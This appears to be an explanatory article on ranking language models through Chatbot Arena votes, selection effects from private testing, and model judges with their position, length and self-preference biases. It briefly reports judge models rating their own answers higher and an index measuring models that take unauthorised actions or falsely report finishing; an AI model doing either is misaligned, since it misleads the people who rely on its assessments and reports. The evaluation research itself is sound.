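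Adjusting the ranking for formatting, length and language together moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. The adjusted ranking agreed less with the Epoch Capabilities Index, although it should have agreed better if style were only a bias. Across 38 models, Spearman's rho with the index was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks and indices tested, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

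Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings. Arena has found that the effects of style vary by type of task, and in August 2025 it returned to unadjusted ratings on its leaderboard for models that search the web. A rival leaderboard, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, also adjusts for how long each answer took to load.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Even if every vote is sound, a voting site's operator still decides which models take part and which results become public. Singh and colleagues examined these decisions using records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in fewer battles than its competitors.

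The main finding of *The Leaderboard Illusion* was that some developers privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only one. The researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. These counts are approximate because models can be wrong about who made them. The paper's conference version adds that the developer with 27 versions then released one model publicly, which ranked second.

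Arena also showed some developers' models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka. Over the whole period, Google received an estimated 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. A developer that runs its own model sees every prompt Arena sends to it, so more battles give it more material for training.

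Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, including 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Removing a model can distort the ratings because the mix of prompts changes over time. For example, Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but was removed early would have had little chance to benefit from that rise. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through put all four in the wrong position in the ranking.

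Singh and colleagues also tested how much training on Arena data can help. They trained a small model three times with different shares of Arena data and compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from Arena. A language model chose the winners.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
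| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, but the MMLU score fell slightly. The training made the model better at Arena's kind of prompt without making it more knowledgeable. Repeated prompts may be part of the reason, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 came up again word for word the next month.

### The best of 27 equal variants

A developer who enters 27 variants and publishes the highest score gains an advantage even if all 27 are equally good. Each measured rating is the model's true strength plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of the 27 ratings is on average 2.0 standard errors above the variants' true strength. The average is 0.56 for 2 variants and 1.54 for 10.

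Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names to see how large the errors are. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with 95% margins of about 21 points, so the standard error was about 11. The highest-scoring of 27 such copies would be expected to score 22 points above its true level, which would suggest a 53% win rate against an equal model. Four other models ranked between the two copies, which were only 17 points apart, so gaining 22 points by chance could move a model up several places.

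This advantage shrinks as new votes come in. If the chosen variant had 1,000 votes in testing and receives 1,000 more after release, the expected excess falls from 22 points to 11. After 9,000 more votes, it is about 2.

But variants usually differ in quality as well. If their true strengths have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best measured score will be about 46 points above the average. About 11 of those points are luck and will fade. The other 35 reflect a real difference in how much voters like that version. A competitor with only one entry cannot choose among versions this way. The version voters like best also may not be the most capable one.

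### Arena's reply and its present policy

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone. It says large companies tested more variants because they built more models, and that Cohere itself had tested nine. LMArena also disputes the share of data that went to open models, which it puts at 40.9%. The two estimates are close when they cover the same categories, since Singh and colleagues' figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%.

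LMArena's strongest objection concerns the size of the selection effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in one place and about 100 points from 10 variants in another. LMArena replied that these numbers depend on how much spread the researchers assumed, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This estimate is plausible for the part due to luck. With 3,000 votes the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 equal variants should score, on average, about 14 points too high. But the estimate doesn't include the gain from choosing a variant that voters really prefer, which LMArena regards as a benefit of testing.

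LMArena is also right that the 112% gain was measured on ArenaHard with a model judge, so it may not carry over to human votes. LMArena also points out that the two identical models had overlapping confidence intervals, but this is less helpful, because developers who select their best score benefit from that random variation. Willison objected that LMArena's first public statements avoided the main issue, that developers could test dozens of models and hide all but the best result.

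Arena has since adopted some of the recommendations:

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including private tests | Only the developer sees the results of private tests |
| Limit the number of private variants, for example to three | No fixed limit, but all developers may test several variants if Arena has capacity |
| Remove proprietary and open models at equal rates | No such rule |
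| Choose matchups that reduce uncertainty most | Usually equal chances, with more battles for new and leading models |
| List all removed models | A public list |

Arena also marks scores from private testing as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes after its release. The new votes address the part of the selection effect that is due to luck, but developers who test many variants still have an advantage. In December 2025, LMArena released the code that calculates the ratings, with *Arena-Rank*. This makes the calculation easier to check but doesn't show how many private variants each developer tried.

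Arena sells detailed analysis of users' feedback to companies, including the developers whose models it ranks. This paid evaluation service was earning $100 million a year by June, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026). IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that Arena raised $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion. These sales give Arena a reason to keep its largest customers happy, though it also needs a reputation for fairness.

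Arena no longer relies on votes alone. In June 2026 it launched Agent Arena, which ranks models on long tasks using signs such as whether users download the finished files or ask for another attempt. In October it added an Alignment Index, which measures how often models take unauthorised actions, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished. These measures can also be flawed. Arena's first score for responding to correction rewarded models for fixing mistakes but not for avoiding them, so Arena changed it within four months.

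### Ranking without the Bradley–Terry formula

Votes can form cycles, as benchmark rankings can, and a Bradley–Terry ranking is then misleading. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. If C and A rarely meet, Bradley–Terry ranks A first and C last. If A and B rarely meet, it ranks B first and A last. The order therefore depends on how often the site shows each matchup. Reweighting can correct for rare matchups, but not for matchups that never occurred.

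*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) proposes DMLRank, a method that doesn't assume this formula. It first estimates how likely each model is to beat each of the others on each prompt, which can be done with any machine-learning method. It then calculates a ranking score from these probabilities. One option is the Borda score, a model's average chance of beating the others. In the example above, all three models have a Borda score of 50%, so they tie. Another option is rank centrality, which scores each model by the share of time a hypothetical user would spend with it if they kept switching between models according to these probabilities.

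The estimated probabilities may be wrong, so DMLRank corrects them with votes. Suppose it predicts that A beats B on 60% of mathematics prompts, but A wins 70% of the mathematics battles people voted on. DMLRank adds 10 percentage points to its estimate, giving more weight to votes from matchups the site rarely showed. It can also use a model judge's predictions in the first step. For a given budget, it can identify which new votes would narrow the confidence intervals most.

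DMLRank still requires every pair of models to have some chance of being matched against each other. A model that Arena retired in 2024 can't be matched against one released in 2026, so no votes compare them directly. The Bradley–Terry model compares them indirectly, through other models, but this works only if its assumptions hold.

### Do French voters agree with Arena's?

The compar:IA service works much like Arena but has different users. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report more than 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026, with about 89% of the data in French. Users don't need an account, and many come through schools and universities. Science and education are the most common topics. Termignon and colleagues caution that the mix of users and prompts affects the ranking, which they describe as indicative rather than definitive.

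Zilinskas and colleagues compared the two sites' rankings of 49 shared models and found a Spearman's rho of 0.79, which means a model's position typically differs by about nine places between the two lists. Such a ranking would help a French buyer rule out weak models, but wouldn't reliably identify the best one.

Language alone probably doesn't explain the differences. When Zilinskas and colleagues used only Arena's French-language ranking, which shared 40 models with compar:IA, rho between the two rankings was 0.78. The two groups of voters may ask different questions or value different things, and some of the disagreement is random error.

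French voters also disagree with benchmarks about some strong models. On compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash was 5th and Gemini 3.1 Pro was 15th, although 3.1 Pro scores almost 15 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Adjusting for style moved them to 12th and 27th, so the older model stayed well ahead. The votes may be a good guide to which model people enjoy using for everyday questions, but they would be a poor reason to choose Gemini 2.5 Flash for difficult scientific work.

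## How reliable is one language model as a grader of others?

Arena needs thousands of votes to distinguish two similar models, and it has to collect new votes for every release. A model judge can compare the models' answers as soon as they are produced. But the resulting ranking can be wrong wherever the judge's verdicts differ from those of the voters or experts it replaces.

### Three forms of judging

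In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described three main ways to use a language model as a judge. In single-answer grading, the judge reads a question and one answer and gives a score, for example from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In the third form, the judge also receives something to grade against, such as a reference answer or a rubric.

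With 200 models, single-answer grading takes 200 verdicts per question, while comparing every pair takes 19,900. Some benchmarks avoid comparing every pair by comparing each model with one fixed baseline. Arena-Hard does this for its 500 prompts, and AlpacaEval 2 for its 805.

Single scores depend heavily on the judge. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had several judges score the same ten models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from writing to mathematics. The average score was 7.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and 9.6 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. An average of 9.6 is also so close to the maximum that it leaves little room to separate strong models.

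### One comparison, step by step

In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 compares answers by GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B to an open-ended question. A program sends GPT-4 the question and both answers, with GPT-3.5's first, and asks for an explanation and a verdict. GPT-4 picks GPT-3.5's answer as more detailed. When the program swaps the order of the answers and asks again, GPT-4 picks Vicuna's, which is now first. The program records a tie because the two verdicts contradict each other.

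Swapping the order of the answers can change which model wins overall. Suppose a judge compares models X and Y on 100 questions. It picks X in both orders on 24 questions, Y in both orders on 36, and whichever answer comes first on the other 40. If X were always shown first, it would win 64 to 36. If the judge sees both orders and each model gets half a point for a tie, Y wins 56 to 44. Using both orders doubles the number of judgments, and the 40 tied questions provide no information about which model is better. Choosing the order at random for each question requires only one judgment per question, and the advantage of being shown first still balances out over a large benchmark.

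### Agreement with people

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge six models' answers to the MT-Bench questions, then compared its verdicts with the votes of 58 people, mostly graduate students. In the main comparison, GPT-4 agreed with the human votes 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. This result did much to establish model judges as a standard method.

Those percentages leave out ties. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, compared with 33% for random verdicts. Agreement also ranged from about 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for models with very different ones. A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that the judge puts two models in the right order, as the next section explains.

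Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, repeated the test with 21 judges from nine providers, collecting about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. They used three benchmarks: 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons with human votes, 350 JudgeBench pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and 2,981 RewardBench pairs of a good answer and a rejected one.

Their main measure was Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance:

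κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often the judge matched the benchmark's labels and p_e is how often it would match them by chance, so kappa is 0 for a judge that does no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The last column of the table shows position bias, measured as how far one position's share of wins differs from 50%.

| Judge | MT-Bench κ | JudgeBench κ | RewardBench κ | Position bias |
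|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 3.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.4 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 5.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 8.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 12.5 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 19.2 points |

On MT-Bench, the best judges agreed with people about 85% of the time but had a kappa of only about 0.5. Most of this gap probably comes from ties, which the percentages leave out. Norman and colleagues attribute it to chance agreement, but adjusting 85% for a one-in-three chance of agreement only lowers it to 0.78. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time in 2023, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.49. The best judges of 2026 therefore look hardly better than GPT-4 on this test, where there is little room for improvement because people also disagree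 with each other.

Differences between judges are much clearer when one answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. A judge that predicts people's preferences well can still be poor at identifying the correct answer. Norman and colleagues switched off reasoning to make the models comparable, so current judges that use reasoning may do better.

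### Preference for a position

Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias of the 21 judges but was also the most repeatable, scoring 0.992 out of 1 for giving the same verdicts when asked again. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but useless, so a repeatability test has to be combined with a test that swaps the order of the answers.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 Guardian science articles and four judges compare the summaries in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed 24% to 53% of verdicts. The favoured position depended on the prompt's layout, and in seven of eight combinations of judge and layout it was the one next to the article.

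*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 78.7% of pairs in one set of long texts when the two texts swapped places. A judge choosing at random would contradict itself on only half the pairs, so GPT-4o-mini must have been choosing by position much of the time.

Zarei and colleagues let judges call two summaries equal and had them compare the summaries on each criterion separately. Together these changes cut by 44% to 65% the share of pairs that received conflicting verdicts when the order of the summaries was swapped. Part of the improvement came from judges calling a pair equal in both orders, which is consistent but doesn't help rank the models.

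Position bias distorts a ranking less than these rates suggest. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) had judges rank texts by how easy they are for students, using teachers' choices as ground truth. The judges were inconsistent mostly on texts of similar difficulty, and a judge's overall bias figures poorly predicted how well it ranked the texts.

### Preference for length

In the study of Guardian summaries, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. Zarei and colleagues then made the models rewrite their summaries until the lengths were nearly equal, and the longer summary's share fell to 57%.

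A judge model may pick the longer answer because it is better, as human voters may. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from quality by padding some answers without improving them and truncating others. Three of its four judges preferred the padded answers, while the fourth, a Claude model, slightly preferred the originals. All four picked the complete answer over the truncated one at least 88% of the time. The three that preferred padding could therefore recognise missing content, but they also favoured length itself.

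Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges and concluded that length bias had become small, though they used a single judging prompt and warn against generalising from it. Later results don't support their conclusion as a general rule. *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a medical study by Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.3 places in a ranking of eight, even among answers by the same model.

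Answer length can affect the final order of models. All three judges that Ayyagari used on AlpacaEval 2 ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were 43% shorter. Ayyagari considers that result confounded by length. The same judges also preferred Qwen3-Next-80B to the larger Qwen3-235B, and that order did not change under two different adjustments for length.

### Preference for a judge's own answers

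A judge that ranks its own answers first may be biased, or its answers may be the best. Ansari and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by comparing the rank a judge gave its own answer with the average rank other judges gave it. Eight models answered 620 real questions from US physicians, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model had written each one.

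Every model placed its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol gave its own answers an average place of about 1.7, while the other seven judges gave them about 4.7. Sol would therefore come first or second if it were the only judge, but it came fourth when all eight judges counted. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competition, but its gap was only 0.97 places because the other judges also put it first.

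Physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't yet show which judges were most accurate. But at least one of the eight models must have ranked itself too high, because together they gave themselves more high places than exist.

The preference extends to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four older open-weight families and never let a judge grade its own output. Qwen answers received 62.0% of the available credit from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges. Yi answers received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both families gained 7.6 points from a related judge. Comparing only the Yi judge's scores for Yi with its scores for other families would have shown no bias, because Yi's answers were weaker.

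Across the four families, the average gain was 6.7 points. In a snapshot of AlpacaEval 2's top ten, eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were smaller than that. Familiarity may explain part of the effect. On average, the judge assigned tokens in a related model's answer about twice the probability it assigned tokens in an unrelated model's answer. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove familiarity causes the effect.

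Not every study finds that models favour their own work. Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in the one model that both wrote and judged summaries. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that self-preference disappeared in a blind task that controlled for quality and for how strict each judge was. When the researchers added labels, judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as another's, whoever had produced it. Ansari and colleagues found that revealing the models' real names slightly reduced self-preference.

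Judges' bias toward their own output varies by judge and task, but it is a particular concern for frontier leaderboards because the most capable judges usually come from the same companies as the leading candidates. Epoch AI also saw models prefer their own output to better human work.

### Different verdicts on repeated runs

A judge can also give different verdicts on an identical prompt. Ayyagari tested four judges with the temperature, a setting for randomness, at zero, which in theory makes a model give the same reply every time. Ten models answered the prompts once, and the judges then compared those stored answers with the baseline's answers ten times.

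On Arena-Hard, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave different verdicts on 4.9% of comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was similar at 5.2%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its verdicts. Gemini's changes all came from 12.5% of the comparisons, on which two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Ayyagari suspects the changes come from how cloud services batch and route requests, but didn't test the causes.

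Most of this instability averages out over 500 prompts. Gemini's top three and top five contained the same models in all ten runs. Sonnet 4.5's top three changed in more than half of the comparisons between runs, because models in neighbouring places were nearly tied.

### Noise from the judge and noise from the prompts

Ayyagari also checked how many of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in each ranking were too close to separate. He redrew the prompts at random many times, picking one of the ten verdicts for each prompt, and counted a pair as too close if the higher model stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of the draws. Between two and seven pairs were too close, depending on the judge and the benchmark.

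To find the cause, he varied the prompts and the judge's verdicts separately. The table gives the number of unresolved pairs out of nine.

| Benchmark and judge | Only prompts vary | Only verdicts vary | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
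| AlpacaEval 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The judge's inconsistency alone would make several pairs of models hard to rank, but the limited number of prompts already leaves nearly all of those pairs unresolved. A perfectly repeatable judge would therefore help very little here. Money for more verdicts is better spent on new prompts than on repeating old ones.

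More prompts can't remove disagreement between judges, because a judge with a consistent preference will repeat it on new prompts. On Arena-Hard, Kendall's tau between Gemini's ranking and Sonnet 4.5's was 0.64, so they ordered about 8 of the 45 pairs of models differently. Gemini and Sonnet 4.6 ordered about 13 pairs differently, for a tau of 0.42. With only ten models, that isn't significantly different from no agreement. Judges from the same company can also disagree, and tau between Haiku and Sonnet 4.6 was 0.56. Gemini and Haiku agreed more closely on Arena-Hard, with a tau of 0.87, and every pair of judges tested on AlpacaEval 2 had a tau at least that high. A length limit had cut off some Arena-Hard answers, and the judges may have differed in how they treated them.

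One of the disagreements looks like self-preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard, and all three Claude judges ranked Qwen higher.

### When is judging easier than answering?

Some answers are much easier to check than to produce. In one MT-Bench question, the task is to find an x for which 4x³ − 9x − 14 = 0. Finding it means solving a cubic equation, but checking the answer x = 2 takes one line, since 32 − 18 − 14 = 0. Comparing two answers can also be easy if one is clearly incomplete or ignores the question.

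This advantage disappears when the judge has to redo the work to find the error. The answers it reads can mislead it, so it can misgrade a question that it would have answered correctly. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to simple mathematics problems that it could solve when asked separately. With the ordinary judging prompt, it failed in 14 of 20 cases. Asking it to solve the problem before grading cut this to 6, though it often copied the mistake it had just read. It failed in only 3 when it first solved the problem without seeing the answers, then used its own solution as a reference for grading.

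But this helps only if the judge can solve the problem. The problems a frontier model still gets wrong are likely to be ones a weaker judge would also get wrong, so the judge may mark the best answer as a mistake. Better models are better judges of correctness. Kappa on JudgeBench rose from 0.31 with GPT-4o to 0.49 with GPT-4.1 and 0.61 with GPT-5.4, while on MT-Bench it stayed near 0.45.

A capable judge doesn't help much if it lacks the evidence needed to check an answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that had to estimate the cost of adding a second floor to a house from three passages of text. It replied that the passages didn't contain enough information. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price of $100 to $300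 per square foot.

On a larger set of such cases, Kumar and colleagues tested three judges with very different prices. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad items a judge flags and the share of good items it accepts, so guessing scores 50%. The judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source text and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. Providing the source therefore improved accuracy far more than switching from the worst judge to the best.

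### What rubrics and reference answers add

A rubric can break one vague decision into many narrow ones. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested yes-or-no criteria that a program could also check, such as whether a text contains no commas. Rubrics produced much less self-preference than pairwise comparison, but about as much as single scores.

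Some bias remained even on purely factual criteria. GPT-5 judged whether programs would pass particular tests and was right 97% of the time. But when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to miss the failure if it had written the program itself. The ratio could be that large partly because GPT-5 made so few errors on other models' programs.

On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by people, self-preference changed scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a group of five judges did. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals were more vulnerable to self-preference than criteria about accuracy. In Ansari and colleagues' study, a rubric made almost no difference to self-preference, which was 1.22 places with their five criteria and 1.26 without. Their criteria were broad, such as accuracy and completeness, and judges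 ranked the answers by overall impression, so this result is weaker evidence about narrow yes-or-no rubrics.

A reference answer helps a judge most when a question has only one right answer. Kumar and colleagues found that it helped on such questions but hurt on news summaries. When the judge already had the original article, adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of the precision that the article had provided. The judge presumably flagged acceptable differences from the reference as errors. For tasks with many good answers, it is better to give the judge the source material.

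### Judges that run checks

Before it decides, an agent judge can gather evidence by running a program, searching for a source or opening the files that another model has changed. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is necessary when the text alone can't show whether a task succeeded. For example, if a model reports that it has updated a database, the judge has to check the database to confirm it.

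So far, giving judges tools has produced uneven gains. On RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle errors despite differences in style, the agent judge TIR-Judge scored 83.7%, compared with 73.9% for the best judge without tools. On JudgeBench it scored 66.7%, a point below the best judge without tools. The other four agent judges scored between 45% and 52%, about the same as guessing.

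These results are weak evidence about agent judges built on frontier models. The systems used small models, and both benchmarks consist of pairs of finished texts, which hardly test a judge's ability to find missing evidence. Agent judges should help most with long tasks that leave files or other results to inspect. They are slower and more expensive than judges that only read.

### The case for model judges

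Model judges are cheap enough to use on a scale that people can't match. In Ayyagari's two pilot studies, 3,700 judgments cost about $33, or less than a cent each. At that price, comparing 200 models with a baseline on 500 prompts, in both orders, would cost about $1,800. A stronger judge would cost more, but still far less than paying experts to read 100,000 answers. Developers can also use a judge whenever they want to test a new version.

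Judges also explain their verdicts, so people can check the reasoning. When voters in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its explanation. The voters found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some of them may have noticed a real mistake in their choice, but a well-written explanation can also persuade people of something false.

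The best argument for model judges is that many decisions don't need a fine ranking. A family preference of 6.7 points can easily reverse the ranking of two models that are one point apart, but not two that are 20 points apart. A developer who wants to discard the worst half of 30 experimental versions can usually rely on one good judge that sees each pair of answers in both orders, as long as the versions differ widely. Choosing between the top two models on a public leaderboard would also require people who can tell which answers are right.

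## How many human labels can a model judge save?

Evaluators who can afford only a few expert grades can have a model judge grade everything, have experts grade a small random sample, and use that sample to correct the judge's grades statistically. These methods work whatever the cause of the judge's bias. But Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that they save few expert labels where experts are needed most. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such method can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

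### Measuring a judge's errors

The theorem applies when every answer is either right or wrong, or when it either wins or loses a comparison. Three numbers describe how a judge treats a model. The true score, b, is the share of the model's answers that are right. The true positive rate, p, is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and the true negative rate, q, is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. They determine the agreement rate, which is how often the judge matches the ground truth, and the judge bias, which is the average score from the judge minus the true score:

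agreement = bp + (1 − b)q

bias = (1 − b)(1 − q) − b(1 − p)

Suppose b is 0.85, p is 0.88 and q is 0.60. Out of 1,000 answers, 850 are right. The judge accepts 748 of these and 60 of the 150 wrong answers. The model therefore scores 80.8% instead of 85%, a bias of −4.2 points. The judge is correct about 748 right answers and 90 wrong ones, so the agreement rate is 83.8%.

A judge's values of p and q can differ from one model to another, so its bias can also differ and change the models' ranking.

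### How a judge can reverse a ranking

Suppose a judge grades answers to 100 yes-or-no questions by answering each question itself and accepting any answer that matches its own. The judge answers 80 questions correctly. Models A and B also get those 80 right, and each gets some of the other 20 right.

| | Right where the judge is right | Right where the judge is wrong | True score | Score from the judge |
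|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 85% | 95% |
| Model B | 80 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 95% | 85% |

On the last 20 questions, the judge rejects every right answer and accepts every wrong one, so B loses 15 marks for right answers. Dorner and colleagues proved that, on yes-or-no questions, the judge always ranks models in the reverse of their true order when they are strictly better than the judge, meaning that they get everything right that the judge does.

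A real model is rarely strictly better than another, but earlier research on classifiers found that the better of two usually comes close. To illustrate the effect, Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4's MMLU answers to grade Claude Sonnet and several invented models, made by correcting some of Claude's mistakes. The ranking was badly wrong, although GPT-4 answers 84% of MMLU correctly. Grading ten real models with answers from Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate, also scrambled their order but didn't fully reverse it.

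A high agreement rate doesn't rule this out. If a judge agrees with the ground truth on a share r of a model's answers, its errors could all go in the same direction and bias the model's score by as much as 1 − r. With 90% agreement, a judge could give 70 points to a model whose true score is 80 and 75 points to one whose true score is 65, putting the weaker model ahead. Agreement of r therefore guarantees the right order only when the true gap is larger than 2(1 − r), or 20 points here. GPT-4's 85% agreement with people on MT-Bench guarantees the order only for gaps above 30 points. Guaranteeing it for a 2-point gap would require agreement above 99% for both models.

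A judge that often disagrees with the correct labels can still rank models well if its errors are random. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that had the correct label for only 60% of MMLU questions and a random wrong one for the rest. It preserved the ranking of models almost perfectly. But an evaluator needs some trusted labels to tell whether a judge's errors on a new model are random.

### Correcting the judge with a few labels

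Prediction-powered inference uses a random sample of expert labels to measure the bias and remove it. The judge grades a large set of N answers, and both the judge and the experts grade a separate sample of n answers. The estimate is

(judge's average on the N answers) + (experts' average − judge's average on the n answers)

In the example, the judge's average is 80.8%. On the shared sample, the experts' average should be about 4.2 points higher than the judge's, so the estimate is about 85%. The estimate is right on average for any judge, because the sample measures the judge's bias for this particular model.

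However, the correction is itself uncertain. The judge and the experts disagree on 16% of the answers, and the mix of disagreements varies between random samples. In this example, the uncertainty is so large that the corrected estimate from 1,000 labels is only about as precise as a plain average of 800. An evaluator would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge and averaging all 1,000 labels.

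The solution is to give the judge less weight. The tuned version of the method starts from the experts' average and adjusts it:

(experts' average on n) + λ(judge's average on N − judge's average on n)

The judge's verdicts show whether the labelled sample was unusually easy or hard. Suppose the experts accept 86% of the labelled answers, and the judge accepts 82.3% of them but only 80.8% of the large set. The labelled sample looks about 1.5 points too easy. The best weight λ for this difference is about 0.39, so the estimate falls by 0.6 points to 85.4%. If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to the experts', the best λ would be zero, and the estimate would use only the experts' labels.

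An older approach, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses the labelled sample to estimate p and q, then calculates which true score would have produced the judge's average. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models and finds that it beats using the labels alone only for some combinations of judge error and model score. Chen, Lu and colleagues proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that even untuned prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples, and that the tuned version makes the best possible use of the data when each answer is marked either right or wrong.

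### Why labels go at most twice as far

How much the judge helps depends on ρ, the correlation between its scores and the experts' scores across a model's answers. If m is the judge's average score, then

ρ² = b(1 − b)(p + q − 1)²/(m(1 − m))

With an unlimited number of judge verdicts, the tuned method multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ², so n labels give the same precision as n/(1 − ρ²) labels without a judge. In the example, ρ² is about 0.19, so 1,000 labels are equivalent to about 1,230, and the standard error falls from 1.13 points to 1.02. Just 10,000 verdicts are enough for most of this gain, making the 1,000 labels equivalent to about 1,210.

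Dorner and colleagues then proved that no other unbiased method can do better if the experts label a random sample and the method uses only the scores, not the questions. Under these conditions, any improvement has to come from a higher ρ².

The last step shows that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge's agreement rate is between 50% and the model's true score. For yes-or-no questions, the agreement rate is the judge's own accuracy, so the condition means the judge is no better than the model. In the example, the judge agrees with the experts 83.8% of the time, slightly less than the 85% it would reach by accepting every answer.

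The best judge that meets the condition still raises many false alarms. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge rejects all 50 wrong answers along with 50 right ones, so half its rejections are mistakes. Its agreement rate is 95%, the same as the model's score. ρ² is then 0.47, and each human label is worth 1.9 labels used without the judge. As the model's score approaches 100%, ρ² approaches one half and this multiplier approaches 2. The proof also gives a tighter limit on the multiplier of 2b, where b is the model's score, which is 1.7 for a model that scores 85%.

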